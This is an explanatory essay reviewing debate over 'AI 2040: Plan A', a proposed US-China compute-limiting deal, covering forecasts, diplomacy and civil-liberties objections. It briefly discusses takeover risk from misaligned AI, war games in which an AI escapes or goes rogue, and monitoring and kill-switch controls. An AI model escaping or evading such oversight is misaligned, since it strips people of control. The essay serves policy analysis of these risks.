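Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, thought the two camps were locked into incompatible views of how fast AI is progressing and how much it will matter. In every version of *AI 2040*, some kind of superintelligence emerges by 2040 unless people make a "herculean effort" to stop it. Detractors call the plan naive about human coordination and a threat to freedom, yet they see nothing naive in assuming that the arrival of superintelligence will go well by default. They do not seem to worry that it might concentrate power, or that people would have no hard power left once AIs did every task better. Buterin thought this position made total sense if AI is a "normal technology", one that people absorb and control as they have earlier inventions, but no sense if superintelligence is possible by 2030 and almost guaranteed by 2040.

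He applies the same test to himself. He would join the detractors if he were confident that AI is a normal technology, and he would be closer to the *AI 2040* camp if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 by default. In that second case, he would consider the plan naive but every other option "naive squared". He is confident of neither and accepts that the truth may be something else. He therefore remains open to a slowdown, but distrusts proposals that would leave one side in control of AI.

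In the meantime he supports work that is useful in both worlds, such as secure hardware, defences against pandemics, secure food supplies and better public debate. He calls this approach d/acc, for defensive acceleration. Mowshowitz agreed that this work is good but said it would not be enough if superintelligence arrived. He also agreed that Plan A would be "a very large mistake" if superintelligence was not coming before 2050.

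Someone as uncertain as Buterin still has to decide whether to support the plan. How sure he needs to be that superintelligence is near depends on how much would be lost by carrying out the plan if it is not. Lifland estimates that Plan A has a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, compared with 25 percent for a race, a gain of 47 percentage points. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence is near, and *c* the loss from carrying out the plan if it is not, measured in equivalent points of takeover risk. The expected gain equals the expected loss when *p* × 47 = (1 − *p*) × *c*. If the loss is equivalent to 5 points of risk, a 10 percent chance of superintelligence is enough to justify the plan. If it is equivalent to 20 points, the chance has to be about 30 percent.

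Mowshowitz considers the argument that Plan A's drawbacks are small enough for people to support it without much confidence in superintelligence. He does not find this obvious, because he thinks the drawbacks would be real whether or not superintelligence is close. Some of them would shrink if AI turned out to be a normal technology. A ceiling on capability hardly matters if progress is too slow to reach it, and Kokotajlo argued that even AI frozen at today's level would transform society over 20 years as much as the internet did. But governments would still have halted training, built an inspection system and taken charge of the chip supply, and those powers might be hard to give back.

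A commenter on Mowshowitz's post questioned whether the case for a pause depends on superintelligence. The commenter argued that mass cyberattacks would fall far short of extinction, but governments might still want to stop the release of dangerous models until they had an agreement. This is a good argument for a short pause in releases but a much weaker one for Plan A's decade of limits.

### Triggers agreed in advance

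Buterin proposed a way for the two camps to cooperate without settling the argument. They would agree now on events that would show AI had become seriously dangerous or disruptive. He suggested super-pandemics, unemployment above 25 percent, or "something involving slaughterbots" (small autonomous weapons that hunt people). If enough of these happened within an agreed period, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown or pause. Both camps could accept the deal because each would expect to be proved right.

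Suppose the camps agreed in January 2027 to watch for those three events until the end of 2031. If two of them happened, the sceptics would support limits on training runs. Otherwise, the worriers would stop campaigning for them. A sceptic who thinks there is a 3 percent chance of two events happening would expect the campaign to end, and would see little risk of having to support limits. A worrier who thinks the chance is 60 percent would expect to get the limits, with the sceptics' support. Both could accept the deal without first agreeing about superintelligence.

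Mowshowitz liked the idea in theory, but asked who would make such an agreement and why anyone should expect the parties to honour it. He said that people had rushed past many supposed red lines "almost without a second thought". The attack on Hugging Face that summer is a plausible example, since many people would once have listed something like it as a cause for alarm. But he also cited the slowdowns that followed Anthropic's Mythos as evidence that governments do respond to alarming events, and nobody had agreed on that trigger in advance.

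His objection is stronger against a binding contract than against what Buterin described. Buterin asked people to become more open-minded, and he thought that if a trigger occurred, the side that had predicted it would gain legitimacy. A public list could do some of that without enforcement, because readers could check what each person had said. Naam has named three kinds of evidence that would change his mind, though he would need to say how much of each would be enough.

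Timing is a bigger problem, at least for the unemployment trigger. Kokotajlo said 2028 in the scenario is still qualitatively like the present, with plenty of well-paid software engineers. The president seeks the deal in 2029, and the AI Futures Project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Unemployment would probably not have reached 25 percent by then, so this trigger would come too late to prevent the superintelligence it was meant to warn about.

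Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), economists at Anthropic, have since published estimates that also support this. They modelled three paths for the economy up to 2030. On the most extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by that year, and the economy is growing by 15 percent a year. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), unemployment on that path would be nearly 12 percent. That is still less than half of Buterin's threshold. A better trigger would measure what happens inside AI companies, such as how much of their research runs without people. Outsiders could check that only if the companies opened their records, so even Buterin's compromise would need some of Plan A's transparency from the start.

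### The scenario's boom

Critics also question the scenario's economic forecasts. In his review for Bayesian Investor, McCluskey reports that US output growth accelerates to just over 80 percent a year in 2033 and stays there through 2039. At that rate, the economy doubles about every fourteen months. According to a footnote that one reader quoted beneath the launch post, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70 percent a year. (The footnote said "200x orders of magnitude", which the reader suggested was a typo.) Growth would be even faster without the plan's limits on chips and robots.

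Only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, compared with about half today. The citizen's dividend replaces lost wages. Benzinga reports it as $45,000 per person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Alexander's account has a different starting point, and the dividend rises more slowly. The United States also pays adults in the rest of the world, apart from China, an average of $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035.

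These payments show how much the scenario depends on the boom. Giving $1 million to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost $270 trillion, more than twice the world's current annual output. James Chanos, an investor known for betting against overvalued companies, joked that the payments would come when SpaceX was worth more than global GDP.

McCluskey thought the growth figures were high but more plausible than most forecasts of AI's effects. His own guess was 30 to 60 percent a year, even though he expected weaker restrictions than *Plan A* proposes. Few other forecasters go nearly that far. *AI in 2040*, a podcast conversation between two Epoch AI researchers, forecasts growth of 10 percent a year by 2035. One of them predicted that economists would call this insanely high and that AI people would call it insanely low.

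| Forecast | Annual growth | Size of the economy after seven years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040*, United States, 2033–39 | just over 80% | more than 60 times larger |
| Bayesian Investor | 30–60% | 6 to 27 times |
| Jones and colleagues, extreme path, 2030 | 15% | 2.7 times |
| Epoch AI, 2035 | 10% | 1.9 times |

The dates and assumptions differ, and Epoch AI's researchers said that their forecasting breaks down by 2040, when things might become very intense. But even 10 percent growth would be extraordinary for a rich country, so many people who reject the scenario's figures still expect AI to change the economy a great deal.

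### How fast would AI spread?

Richard Ngo doubted both halves of the forecast. He did not expect AI's progress to generalise from coding or mathematics to very different work, and he thought the scenario had AI spreading through the economy too quickly. Mowshowitz took the doubt about economic spread more seriously, and would not bet on a strong version of the claim about generalisation.

The most concrete case for slow diffusion came from the reader who deploys AI in companies and had pointed to liability, procurement and unwritten know-how. The reader called these obstacles a "muck layer" that looks negligible until somebody examines it in detail. The reader also cited the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, on which AI had recently reached 16 percent. Those projects have clear instructions and a defined result, so they already leave out most of these obstacles.

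Some economists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also argued that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and that businesses need time to integrate new tools. An Epoch AI researcher said, by contrast, that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks to adoption did not seem to exist in practice. Both can be right, because people can open a chatbot account in minutes even though reorganising an insurance company around AI takes years.

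Kokotajlo also allows for some delay. He estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year, but expects the first company to build AI capable of it to earn far less at first. The company would still need enough computers to run copies of the AI, and would have to work through "frictions and deployment lags". He and the reader disagree mostly about how long this would take.

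Shakeel Hashim answers that slower growth would leave the plan's recommendations largely intact. That is a good answer if AI is powerful but companies are slow to adopt it. A laboratory could automate its own research while hospitals and law firms were still negotiating contracts, so the danger of losing control would hardly change. But his answer fails if growth is slow because AI's skills do not generalise, since superintelligence would then also be further away and there would be much less reason to slow AI development.

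Slow adoption of AI by companies could also make the deal less likely. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 election partly because voters have begun to feel its effects on jobs. With slower adoption, fewer voters would be alarmed and the next president would have less reason to approach China, even if the laboratories were just as close to superintelligence and the plan were just as necessary.

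### What current trends suggest

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo first cites METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI agents can complete alone, based on how long a person would need. That length has grown exponentially for years. *AI 2027* predicted that it would grow even faster, and Kokotajlo says this seems to be happening. He cannot be sure, because the best models are now too capable for METR's test and METR has mostly stopped publishing scores.

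This trend makes it hard to argue that AI is about to stop improving. It is weaker evidence that AI's skills will generalise, because a computer can test a program but not a business decision. AI research falls somewhere in between. Researchers can measure whether a new model performs better, as Kokotajlo says, but somebody still has to choose which ideas are worth trying.

Kokotajlo also cites revenue. He said in July that Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion a year within two years if its growth continued, though he did not expect it to. OpenAI is growing more slowly, but if its revenue keeps roughly tripling every year, it will be very high in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo guesses that a company might be earning $1 trillion to $4 trillion when it first builds AI able to automate the economy. But revenue depends on adoption as well as ability, because customers won't pay much for AI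 until they put it to use. If the muck layer is as thick as the reader thinks, revenue could level off while the labs kept automating their own research.

In September, Anthropic's economists gave a wide range of possible economic effects from AI. On the most modest path that Jones and colleagues modelled, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. On the middle path, Axios reports, GDP is 8.3 percent larger by 2030 and unemployment rises to 4.6 percent. Peter McCrory, one of the economists, said that none of these paths is predetermined. Even on the extreme path, growth would have to increase more than fivefold in the three years after 2030 to match the scenario's figure for 2033.

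## Would the United States and China make such a deal?

Some critics doubted that Washington and Beijing would ever agree to Plan A, an objection that applies even if superintelligence arrives by 2030. Bryce Nyeggen, a commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, called the scenario "pure fantasy" because he thought it glossed over relations between the two countries. Albergotti had similarly compared the diplomacy to a fairy tale. Other critics were more specific but disagreed about who would refuse.

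The objections about China matter most to whether the scenario is realistic. AI 2040: Plan A stipulates wise decisions only by the United States, so China's agreement to the deal is a forecast, which critics can dispute just as they can dispute the growth figures.

### Equality or an American lead

A commenter named Yishan thought China might accept equality with the United States in AI, but never a deal that enshrined American superiority. Another commenter, Prakash, agreed and added that America would insist on staying ahead. If they are right, there is no zone of possible agreement, meaning no terms that both governments would prefer to having no deal.

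Suppose the two governments bargain only over how much computing power China may have for each unit America has. If China demands at least 1 and America will allow at most 0.8, they cannot agree, however skilled their diplomats are. But each side's limit depends on what it expects to happen without a deal. If China came to believe that it would end up with 0.2 and face an American superintelligence if the race continued, it might settle for 0.5. Both governments could then accept any figure from 0.5 to 0.8.

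Plan A's figure falls in that range. According to Hamamoto, the scenario gives 35 percent of compute and robots to the United States, 20 percent to China and 45 percent to the rest of the world, so China gets about 0.57 units for each American one. Kokotajlo confirmed in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the United States would keep its lead in compute but give up its lead in algorithms, because China could read the published research. He called giving up the algorithmic lead a serious concession to China and part of the reason China might accept.

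Under these terms, America would be superior in the number of AIs it could run, but not necessarily in their capability, because both countries would be under the same ceiling. Running fewer AIs would be a large disadvantage for China in a world where AIs do most of the work, and Yishan could fairly say that the deal makes the disadvantage permanent.

Mowshowitz replied that Plan A takes the balance into account, since its scenario adjusts terms such as each country's share of robots. But the adjustment for robots goes against China. Peter McCluskey had pointed out in his review that China currently leads in robots, and under the 35/20 split it would have little more than half of America's allowance. To accept the deal, Beijing would have to value the American algorithms, and protection from an American superintelligence, more than its lead in robots.

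Yishan suggested a variant, "Plan A1", that would start from equality between the two countries. Mowshowitz thought this would fail in Washington, because even a maximally wise and cooperative American government could not grant equality without getting a lot in return, especially if China demanded it from the start. He conceded that if Yishan was right about China, there were probably no terms both countries would accept, though desperate times could change that. He also thought there was so much to gain from a deal that they might reach one anyway.

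Kokotajlo has no strong opinion about the exact terms. He told Rodriguez that people who find the deal too generous to China can propose a less generous one, and that he expects a lot of bargaining. Bargaining would help if some terms are acceptable to both sides. If none are, changing the split only changes which side refuses, and the negotiators would have to add something that one side values more than the other does. Access to algorithms is the best candidate, because China would gain years of research and America could see what Chinese laboratories are doing.

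All of these people were guessing at Beijing's limits from outside, and Mowshowitz wrote that the discussion could use more Chinese perspectives.

### What each government would have to believe

Kokotajlo is not much more hopeful than Yishan about China's present position. He told Rodriguez that Chinese leaders probably do not take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and probably think time is on their side. As long as they hold both views, he said, they are unlikely to want a deal.

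He thinks either belief could change. Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face might make Chinese leaders worry about control. They might also realise that America's advantage in compute will keep it ahead, and that they cannot plan over decades if superintelligence is a few years away. Even a six-month American lead could then look intolerable to them.

But the same American lead makes the United States less interested in a deal. When asked which side was less likely to end up wanting one, Kokotajlo tentatively chose the United States, because a country in the lead tends to think the situation is fine. A deal based only on the balance of power would therefore require China to realise that it is losing and the United States to decide not to press its advantage. Fear of AI itself would make a deal easier, because both countries would see less value in winning.

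Kokotajlo had two other arguments for Americans who do not share that fear. The first is that national security officials want to beat China partly because America is a democracy, so they should also worry that a president or chief executive could use superintelligence to become a dictator. The second is that rivals who expect to lose everything might start a war before America finishes building superintelligence. He thought these arguments should appeal to nearly everyone, but he called the president, who would have to sign the deal, and the heads of AI companies "the hardest case", because they might hope to control the superintelligence themselves.

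AI 2040's short scenarios for Plans B, C and D suggest that any negotiations with China would fail because the United States would not let China verify American compliance. In Hamamoto's summary of Plan C, China insists on checking for itself, and Washington refuses to admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres. Plan A differs mainly in that the president lets them in. Foreign inspectors inside a secure building may be the part of the plan that a senator can most easily attack, even though the plan would also publish nearly all American AI research.

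Even if both governments wanted a deal, it could fail because China could not account for all its chips. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers get around them. If Beijing does not know where the smuggled chips are, it cannot show them to American inspectors, who would suspect a secret project. Kokotajlo said the controls had probably made cooperation less likely, and that he would either enforce them properly or repeal them. He said Beijing's ability to find China's chips matters more for a deal than Washington's.

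### Voters and hawks

Poplicola, another commenter, thought the scenario underrated American hostility to China. In Poplicola's view, many Americans see authoritarianism, at least abroad, as the real existential threat, and would think that publishing American algorithms helped an enemy, regardless of its effect on safety. Kokotajlo's argument about dictatorship at home is an answer to them only if they believe AI could give an American leader that much power.

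A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, compared the deal to Richard Nixon's opening to China in 1972. The reader wrote that only Nixon could have done it, and that Plan A would likewise need a right-wing president with firm support. Hawks find it harder to accuse a president they trust of weakness. If this is right, the plan's chances depend heavily on who wins the 2028 presidential election, which AI 2040: Plan A deliberately leaves open.

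In a comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post, a reader who admired the scenario doubted that politicians would connect AI with China. The reader said that most candidates see them as separate issues, and that linking them requires believing in a race to superintelligence. The reader thought voters who disliked AI companies would be more attracted to the simpler idea of the government taking the companies over. The reader complained that the scenario leaves this option out, thought existing law might allow it, and pointed out that America had once banned alcohol. Plan B comes close to this option, since its president takes control of the main laboratories' combined work.

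Canadian voters would also have a say, because Plan A puts China's new data centres in Canada. Kyle Corbitt found the technology roughly plausible but the politics naive. He thought no economic benefit would persuade Canadian voters, especially if the pitch was that Canada is a "soft target for the US". Mowshowitz did not think this was an especially hard part of the plan if the money was good enough.

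Rodriguez raised the same point with Kokotajlo, saying that if she were a Canadian citizen, she might protest quite a lot. He replied that the plan does not depend on Canada and that negotiators could choose another country that wanted the business. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and might ask for a share of the data centres or a view of what happens inside them. But few countries could replace Canada, because American forces would need to reach the data centres easily and Chinese forces would have to be unable to defend them. The kill switches are a better answer to Corbitt, because if both governments trusted them, China could build its data centres at home and Canadians would not have to vote on them.

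### Is it a race at all?

Unlike Poplicola, Richard Ngo thought the scenario made too much of a race with China, and that domestic concerns about AI might drive policy more strongly in both countries. Kokotajlo summarised the criticism in his Lawfare interview: the group may reinforce a harmful idea by writing about the race so much, and it might do better to deny that anyone can win it, since the leader would lose control of its own AIs.

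Larsen defended the framing by saying that people in Washington already think and talk in these terms. Mowshowitz said he had always hated the framing and had fought it for years, but he agreed with Larsen. He predicted that most readers would dismiss a scenario that left out the two countries' distrust of each other. He also thought Ngo was conflating a planned national race with the present situation, in which American companies go as fast as they like and officials reject any restraint as losing to China. He agreed that a planned race is not happening and is not likely soon.

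Kokotajlo conceded more, telling Rodriguez that the scenario was "too DC-brained" because it was written as if America could not regulate AI until China did the same, when much of the American public already wants regulation regardless. He now wishes the story had begun with America adopting rules and then inviting China to match them. He thinks this is more plausible and a better strategy, because China is more likely to take an offer from a government seriously if that government has already restrained its own companies. Starting at home would also save time, which matters because he thinks companies may well automate AI research before the scenario's deal begins.

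His main suggestion was to limit companies to using 20 percent of their compute for research and training, down from perhaps half now, and to reserve the other 80 percent for serving customers. He thought regulators could check this without much expertise, and guessed that it would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. That fits the rule of thumb he gave Lawfare, that research with a tenth of the compute goes about a third as fast. By that rule, the cut would slow progress by about 35 percent.

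The usual objection is that China would catch up. Kokotajlo replied that Chinese laboratories copy, steal or learn from so much American work that slowing America may be the most effective way to slow China. The AI Futures Project developed the idea in an August post, *How to pace the US frontier*. Hamamoto lists its four tentative options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally;
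- minimum shares of compute for outside customers (say 70 percent) and for transparent safety work (say 25 percent);
- a limit on which models may automate AI research, for example only those that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce.

Starting with domestic rules avoids the problem that Yishan and Prakash raised, because they don't need China's agreement. But it may make a later deal harder to get. Kokotajlo expects China to negotiate once it sees that it cannot catch up, and he admits that American restraint would help it catch up a little. That restraint would make America's offer more credible but give China slightly less reason to accept it. Which effect is larger depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that there is little public information about this.

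### What the Covid comparison supports

Several people answered the charge of political naivety by pointing to 2020. The commenter dave kasten predicted that events would soon make a huge share of the reactions to Plan A out of date, as they would have done to any January 2020 estimate of how likely Donald Trump was to approve Covid unemployment benefits. Mowshowitz listed other measures that had seemed impossible: closing all "non-essential" businesses, handing out trillions of dollars and requiring vaccinations. He added that governments did all this over a disease with only a low single-digit chance of killing those who caught it. He thought more planning in January and February would have been extremely valuable, though most people would have called the planners crazy.

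The pandemic response is good evidence that governments can quickly adopt drastic policies they had not considered before. But most of those policies were national. A government could close its schools without getting a rival's permission or proving to the rival that they were closed. The United States and China spent much of 2020 blaming each other for the pandemic. The comparison therefore supports the domestic half of Plan A, such as an American halt on training runs, much better than it supports a treaty. It also fits the approach Kokotajlo now prefers, in which America acts first.

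The early Covid planners also didn't need to know how the public would react. By March 2020 hospitals were filling up, and people could see the danger without relying on forecasts. A government that waits for equally obvious harm from AI may miss the best time for a deal.

Kokotajlo cited the American-Soviet alliance in World War II as a precedent for cooperation between hostile powers. The Soviet Union had cooperated with Nazi Germany and attacked Poland and Finland, yet it became America's ally after Hitler invaded it in 1941. The two countries planned the war together while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo expects Plan A to look more like that alliance than like a treaty ceremony, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact.

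The wartime alliance, unlike the Covid comparison, shows that rivals can cooperate closely without trust. But both rivals had an enemy whose armies were already attacking. He also discussed the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, in which powers that were ahead accepted some restraint. He thought the case for restraint is stronger with AI, because a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it or to help its president become a dictator. That argument, too, would persuade only leaders who already believe that AI could do those things.

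Mowshowitz made a more general point, that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until the parties signed them. This is true, but many treaties that were never signed also called for concessions that looked impossible. This history is a reason not to rule Plan A out, but it is little help in estimating the plan's odds.

The AI Futures Project has some evidence of its own from about 100 war games, in which participants play governments, companies and AIs as AI research becomes automated. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the American and Chinese players quite often agree to shut down their data centres, though not in most games. They usually agree too late, after an AI has escaped or gone rogue. In three or four games, one or both countries kept a secret project running on smuggled chips after agreeing to the shutdown. Players in a game about AI danger are probably quicker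 to see that danger than real presidents, so the games may make agreement look easier than it is. But the late shutdowns do support Plan A's case for preparing the inspections in advance.

### Kokotajlo's odds

Kokotajlo had put the chance that Plan A will happen at 15 percent, the top of the range in the scenario's supplement. By 3 August, when he recorded the Lawfare interview, he had raised it to 18 percent and lowered his estimate for Plan D, the race, from 30 percent to 20. Frazier read out the new figures in the interview.

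Frazier linked the change to the Hugging Face attack, which happened after the scenario came out. In the same interview, Kokotajlo mentioned another encouraging event: more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic then more or less endorsed it. Kokotajlo had also told Rodriguez how quickly the Trump administration had gone from opposing all AI regulation to ordering that a Claude model no longer be deployed, out of concern that people could get around its safeguards.

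Kokotajlo lowered his probability for Plan D by ten percentage points but raised Plan A's by only three. The other seven went to other courses, such as slowing down at home, sabotaging China or shutting AI down. He had become noticeably more confident that governments would do something, but only slightly more confident that they would follow Plan A. He still told Rodriguez that any major deal with China seemed unlikely, and that total research transparency was probably the least likely part of the plan.

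### The test in September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, and promised that progress would "still seem fast". Much of his argument resembles Plan A's case for buying time.

His rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. Companies that were behind had welcomed a slowdown proposed by the leader, and Plan A needs China to do the same. But welcoming an essay doesn't commit a company to anything, and these companies all answer to one government that could enforce the same rules on each of them.

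Amodei's views on China also show how far the American debate was from Yishan's equal terms. He warned in the essay that declining to build AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. According to Shultz (2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*), he told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Bauschard (2026, *The Race to What?*) agreed with him that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asked how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Since even Amodei, who is calling for a slowdown, wants America to stay well ahead, Prakash was probably right about the American side.

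Others thought Amodei was not hawkish enough. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) called him possibly "the most annoying CEO in the country". Trump wrote many Truth Social posts about AI that week and still described it as a contest with a winner. Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Poplicola said the scenario had underrated this kind of hostility, which Amodei's proposal drew even though it was much milder than publishing America's algorithms.

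Yet Trump was also preparing to meet Xi Jinping. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda. In the scenario, an American president does not propose cooperation until 2029. The two leaders could discuss AI without discussing inspectors, though, and Plan A cannot begin until each country lets the other's inspectors in.

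## Would limits on computing power threaten liberty?

Inspections also worry people because equipment that shows the Chinese government what an American data centre is doing could show the US government what Americans are doing with AI. Some critics called Plan A an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon", and Scott Alexander answered them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026).

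### What the plan would restrict

Most of the rules apply to companies that make AI chips, own them in bulk or train models on them. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* separates research data centres, where companies train models and run experiments, from inference data centres, which may run only approved models for customers. Companies would still own and operate the research sites, but American and Chinese monitors would make sure the companies logged their activities.

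| Who | What they would have to do | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Register, accept inspections, sell only to licensed customers | Make and sell chips for profit |
| Owners of AI chips | Register, accept inspections, get permission to resell, install controls that let either government halt the chips | Own data centres and sell computing time |
| Companies that train models | Work in monitored data centres, publish code and methods, stay under the common ceiling | Keep model weights and much of the training data secret |
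| Businesses that use AI to build robots or chip-making equipment, or for research relevant to engineered pandemics | Keep logs of what the AIs do | Use approved models |
| Ordinary users | Nothing | Use chatbots and agents, keep their phones and laptops, run existing open models |

The plan puts most everyday uses, including chatbots, legal work and medicine, in its lowest risk tier. Companies could offer these with zero data retention, keeping no record of what a customer asks or what the AI answers. But only models behind the frontier could run with full zero data retention, and filters would still screen requests for misuse, as they do today.

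Under Plan A, nobody could train new open-weight models after 2030, though the authorities would not search anyone's computer for old ones. According to *Introducing Plan A*, governments would also confine AI-assisted economic growth to special zones that all participating countries monitor heavily.

### Naam's constitutional objection

Ramez Naam listed the scenario's main restrictions before criticising it, and Mowshowitz credited him for this in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. Naam concluded that the proposals "violate at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments". The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and the press, and the Fourth protects against unreasonable searches.

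Naam accepted that Plan A was well-intentioned. He wrote that it reflected a sincere belief that runaway AI is a greater risk than China's oppression of millions of people today, or than the ideologies that killed tens of millions in the twentieth century. He profoundly disagreed and called the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism". In his view, AI safety has to preserve a private, decentralised society in which companies compete and private actors and governments check one another's power.

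Another commenter replied that the plan is anti-authoritarian and contains many safeguards, including ways of "watching the watchers". Naam accepted that the plan's intent was anti-authoritarian but said its "actual proposals are profoundly authoritarian". He added that much of the twentieth century had followed the same pattern. He does not oppose all regulation, and favours outside audits and more work on safety and transparency.

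Naam's objection concerned the spirit of the amendments, and he did not predict that a court would strike the plan down. His First Amendment charge best fits the rules that would require companies to publish research they want to keep secret and forbid them to publish model weights. Researchers could still speak freely to one another, and the AI Futures Project defended that freedom when a reader wanted to limit it.

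The Fourth Amendment charge is more serious because it concerns what governments could learn about everyone who uses AI. Its seriousness depends on who could read customers' conversations. The table omits this and lists only "nothing" for ordinary users.

### Krier's case for muddling through

Séb Krier said that people's reactions depend on whether they most fear AIs, companies or governments. His own critique, which *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes at length, is mostly about governments. He agrees that concentrated commercial power is bad, but argues that the state enabled past horrors more often than commerce did. He writes that if companies have too much power, handing it to somebody else is no solution.

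He worries about tools in the plan such as taps on data-centre networks and the ability to shut down 90 percent of the computing used for training. He thinks the verification system is good for catching a government that cheats on the deal, but not for stopping one that abuses its own citizens.

Krier also objects to having a master plan. Governments usually write strategies that leave them plenty of options, he argues, while a step-by-step plan for AI and the entire economy ends up looking like central planning. He prefers the trial and error that societies have always relied on, with precautions only for a narrow set of risks such as biosecurity. People learn about a technology by developing it, and he thinks they would know far less about AI today if they had paused at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He also prefers competing, distributed institutions to top-down controls.

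The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A gives muddling through its best chance of working. Companies would have about ten years to try out ways of aligning AI before they had to trust it, compared with a few months at most under the other plans, and outsiders could study the results. Regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research practices, and several of the limits would work through tradable permits. This is a strong reply if an intelligence explosion is coming, since trial and error requires time to notice the errors. If AI will advance gradually anyway, the trial and error Krier wants can happen without the treaty.

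The group replied that the government already has plenty of power. A president can block a model with export controls or take control of a company through the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. The group argued that the network taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what the US government can already see.

One reader who was disappointed by the reply pointed out that using such powers takes a lot of political capital, and that the government may lose in court. A president who has to fight for access to a company's computers may not bother, or may fail, while one who inherits working monitors in every large data centre has much less to overcome. In the same discussion, one of the plan's authors conceded that Plan A involves governments in AI more than the status quo does, and that this is "a genuine downside" for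 anyone who expects them to do harm.

### Alexander's comparison with medicines

Alexander separates the direct harm of a regulation from the harm of enforcing it. A ban on cocaine directly stops people from enjoying cocaine, but enforcing it has also led to unannounced police raids, street searches and drug cartels. He expects the direct harm of Plan A's chip rules to be a rise of perhaps a few percent in chip prices, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 percent a year. He therefore thinks people who talk about dystopia must mean the harm from enforcement.

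Alexander argues that this would be small too, because the rules resemble those for controlled medicines such as the anxiety drug Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies must also record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. As a psychiatrist, he finds the system extremely annoying because it creates paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and the drug rules have not created a surveillance state. He says chip factories should be easier to regulate than Xanax factories because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

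He guesses that Plan A would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th percentile to the 95th among American industries for how annoying its regulations are. A chip expert he consulted guessed that it would move from the 20th to the 95th.

Alexander's comparison of Xanax and cocaine is useful for judging the rest of the plan. Xanax rules are fairly easy to enforce because the government can watch a small number of factories and pharmacies, while a cocaine ban is hard to enforce because many people want the drug and can hide it. Large AI chips are much more like Xanax, since an H100 costs about $40,000 and few people have one at home.

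Plan A's limits on computing power could eventually extend to personal computers. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. No one could do that in secret today. But if production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, Plan A suggests that governments might have to limit it with tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI. Alexander says that would happen in the mid-2030s at current rates of growth, though an economic boom could bring it forward.

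He presents the redesign as the less intrusive option, since redesigned chips would need no tax or limit. But the redesign may be harder than he suggests. Computer graphics and AI training both depend on huge numbers of multiplications and additions, so a chip made worse at AI training may also be worse at graphics. The alternative is software that detects what the owner is running and blocks AI training, which is close to what the critics fear.

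### Controls that already exist

Alexander also argues that people already live with much of what they object to. He lists five chip controls that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026, including identity checks on chipmakers' customers, checks on those customers' own customers, and certified physical security at the sites that hold the chips. He says he had heard no complaint about them from the people who thought Plan A would end human freedom. Congress was also considering more controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reported in April that a House committee had advanced a range of export control bills, and that the Chip Security Act, meant to stop the diversion of American chips to China, was moving through Congress separately.

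The January controls came with a decision to sell some chips to China, whereas Plan A would also regulate chips that never leave the United States. Still, the controls support Alexander's prediction that governments will impose many of the plan's restrictions anyway, for worse reasons and without the benefits.

Alexander makes a similar point about chatbots. In February, a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned his account months earlier, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company decided not to. Alexander says that employees already read alarming conversations and discuss whether to report them, and that Plan A would end this by requiring zero data retention for consumer AIs.

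Mowshowitz lists older restrictions that free countries accept: wartime controls, income tax reporting, the war on drugs, and rules about who may provide healthcare or build houses. He would like to repeal many of them, but he thinks nobody should call America, Britain or the European Union authoritarian because of them, or compare limits on computing with fascism and communism. He considers many of the older restrictions worse violations of the First and Fourth Amendments than anything in Plan A.

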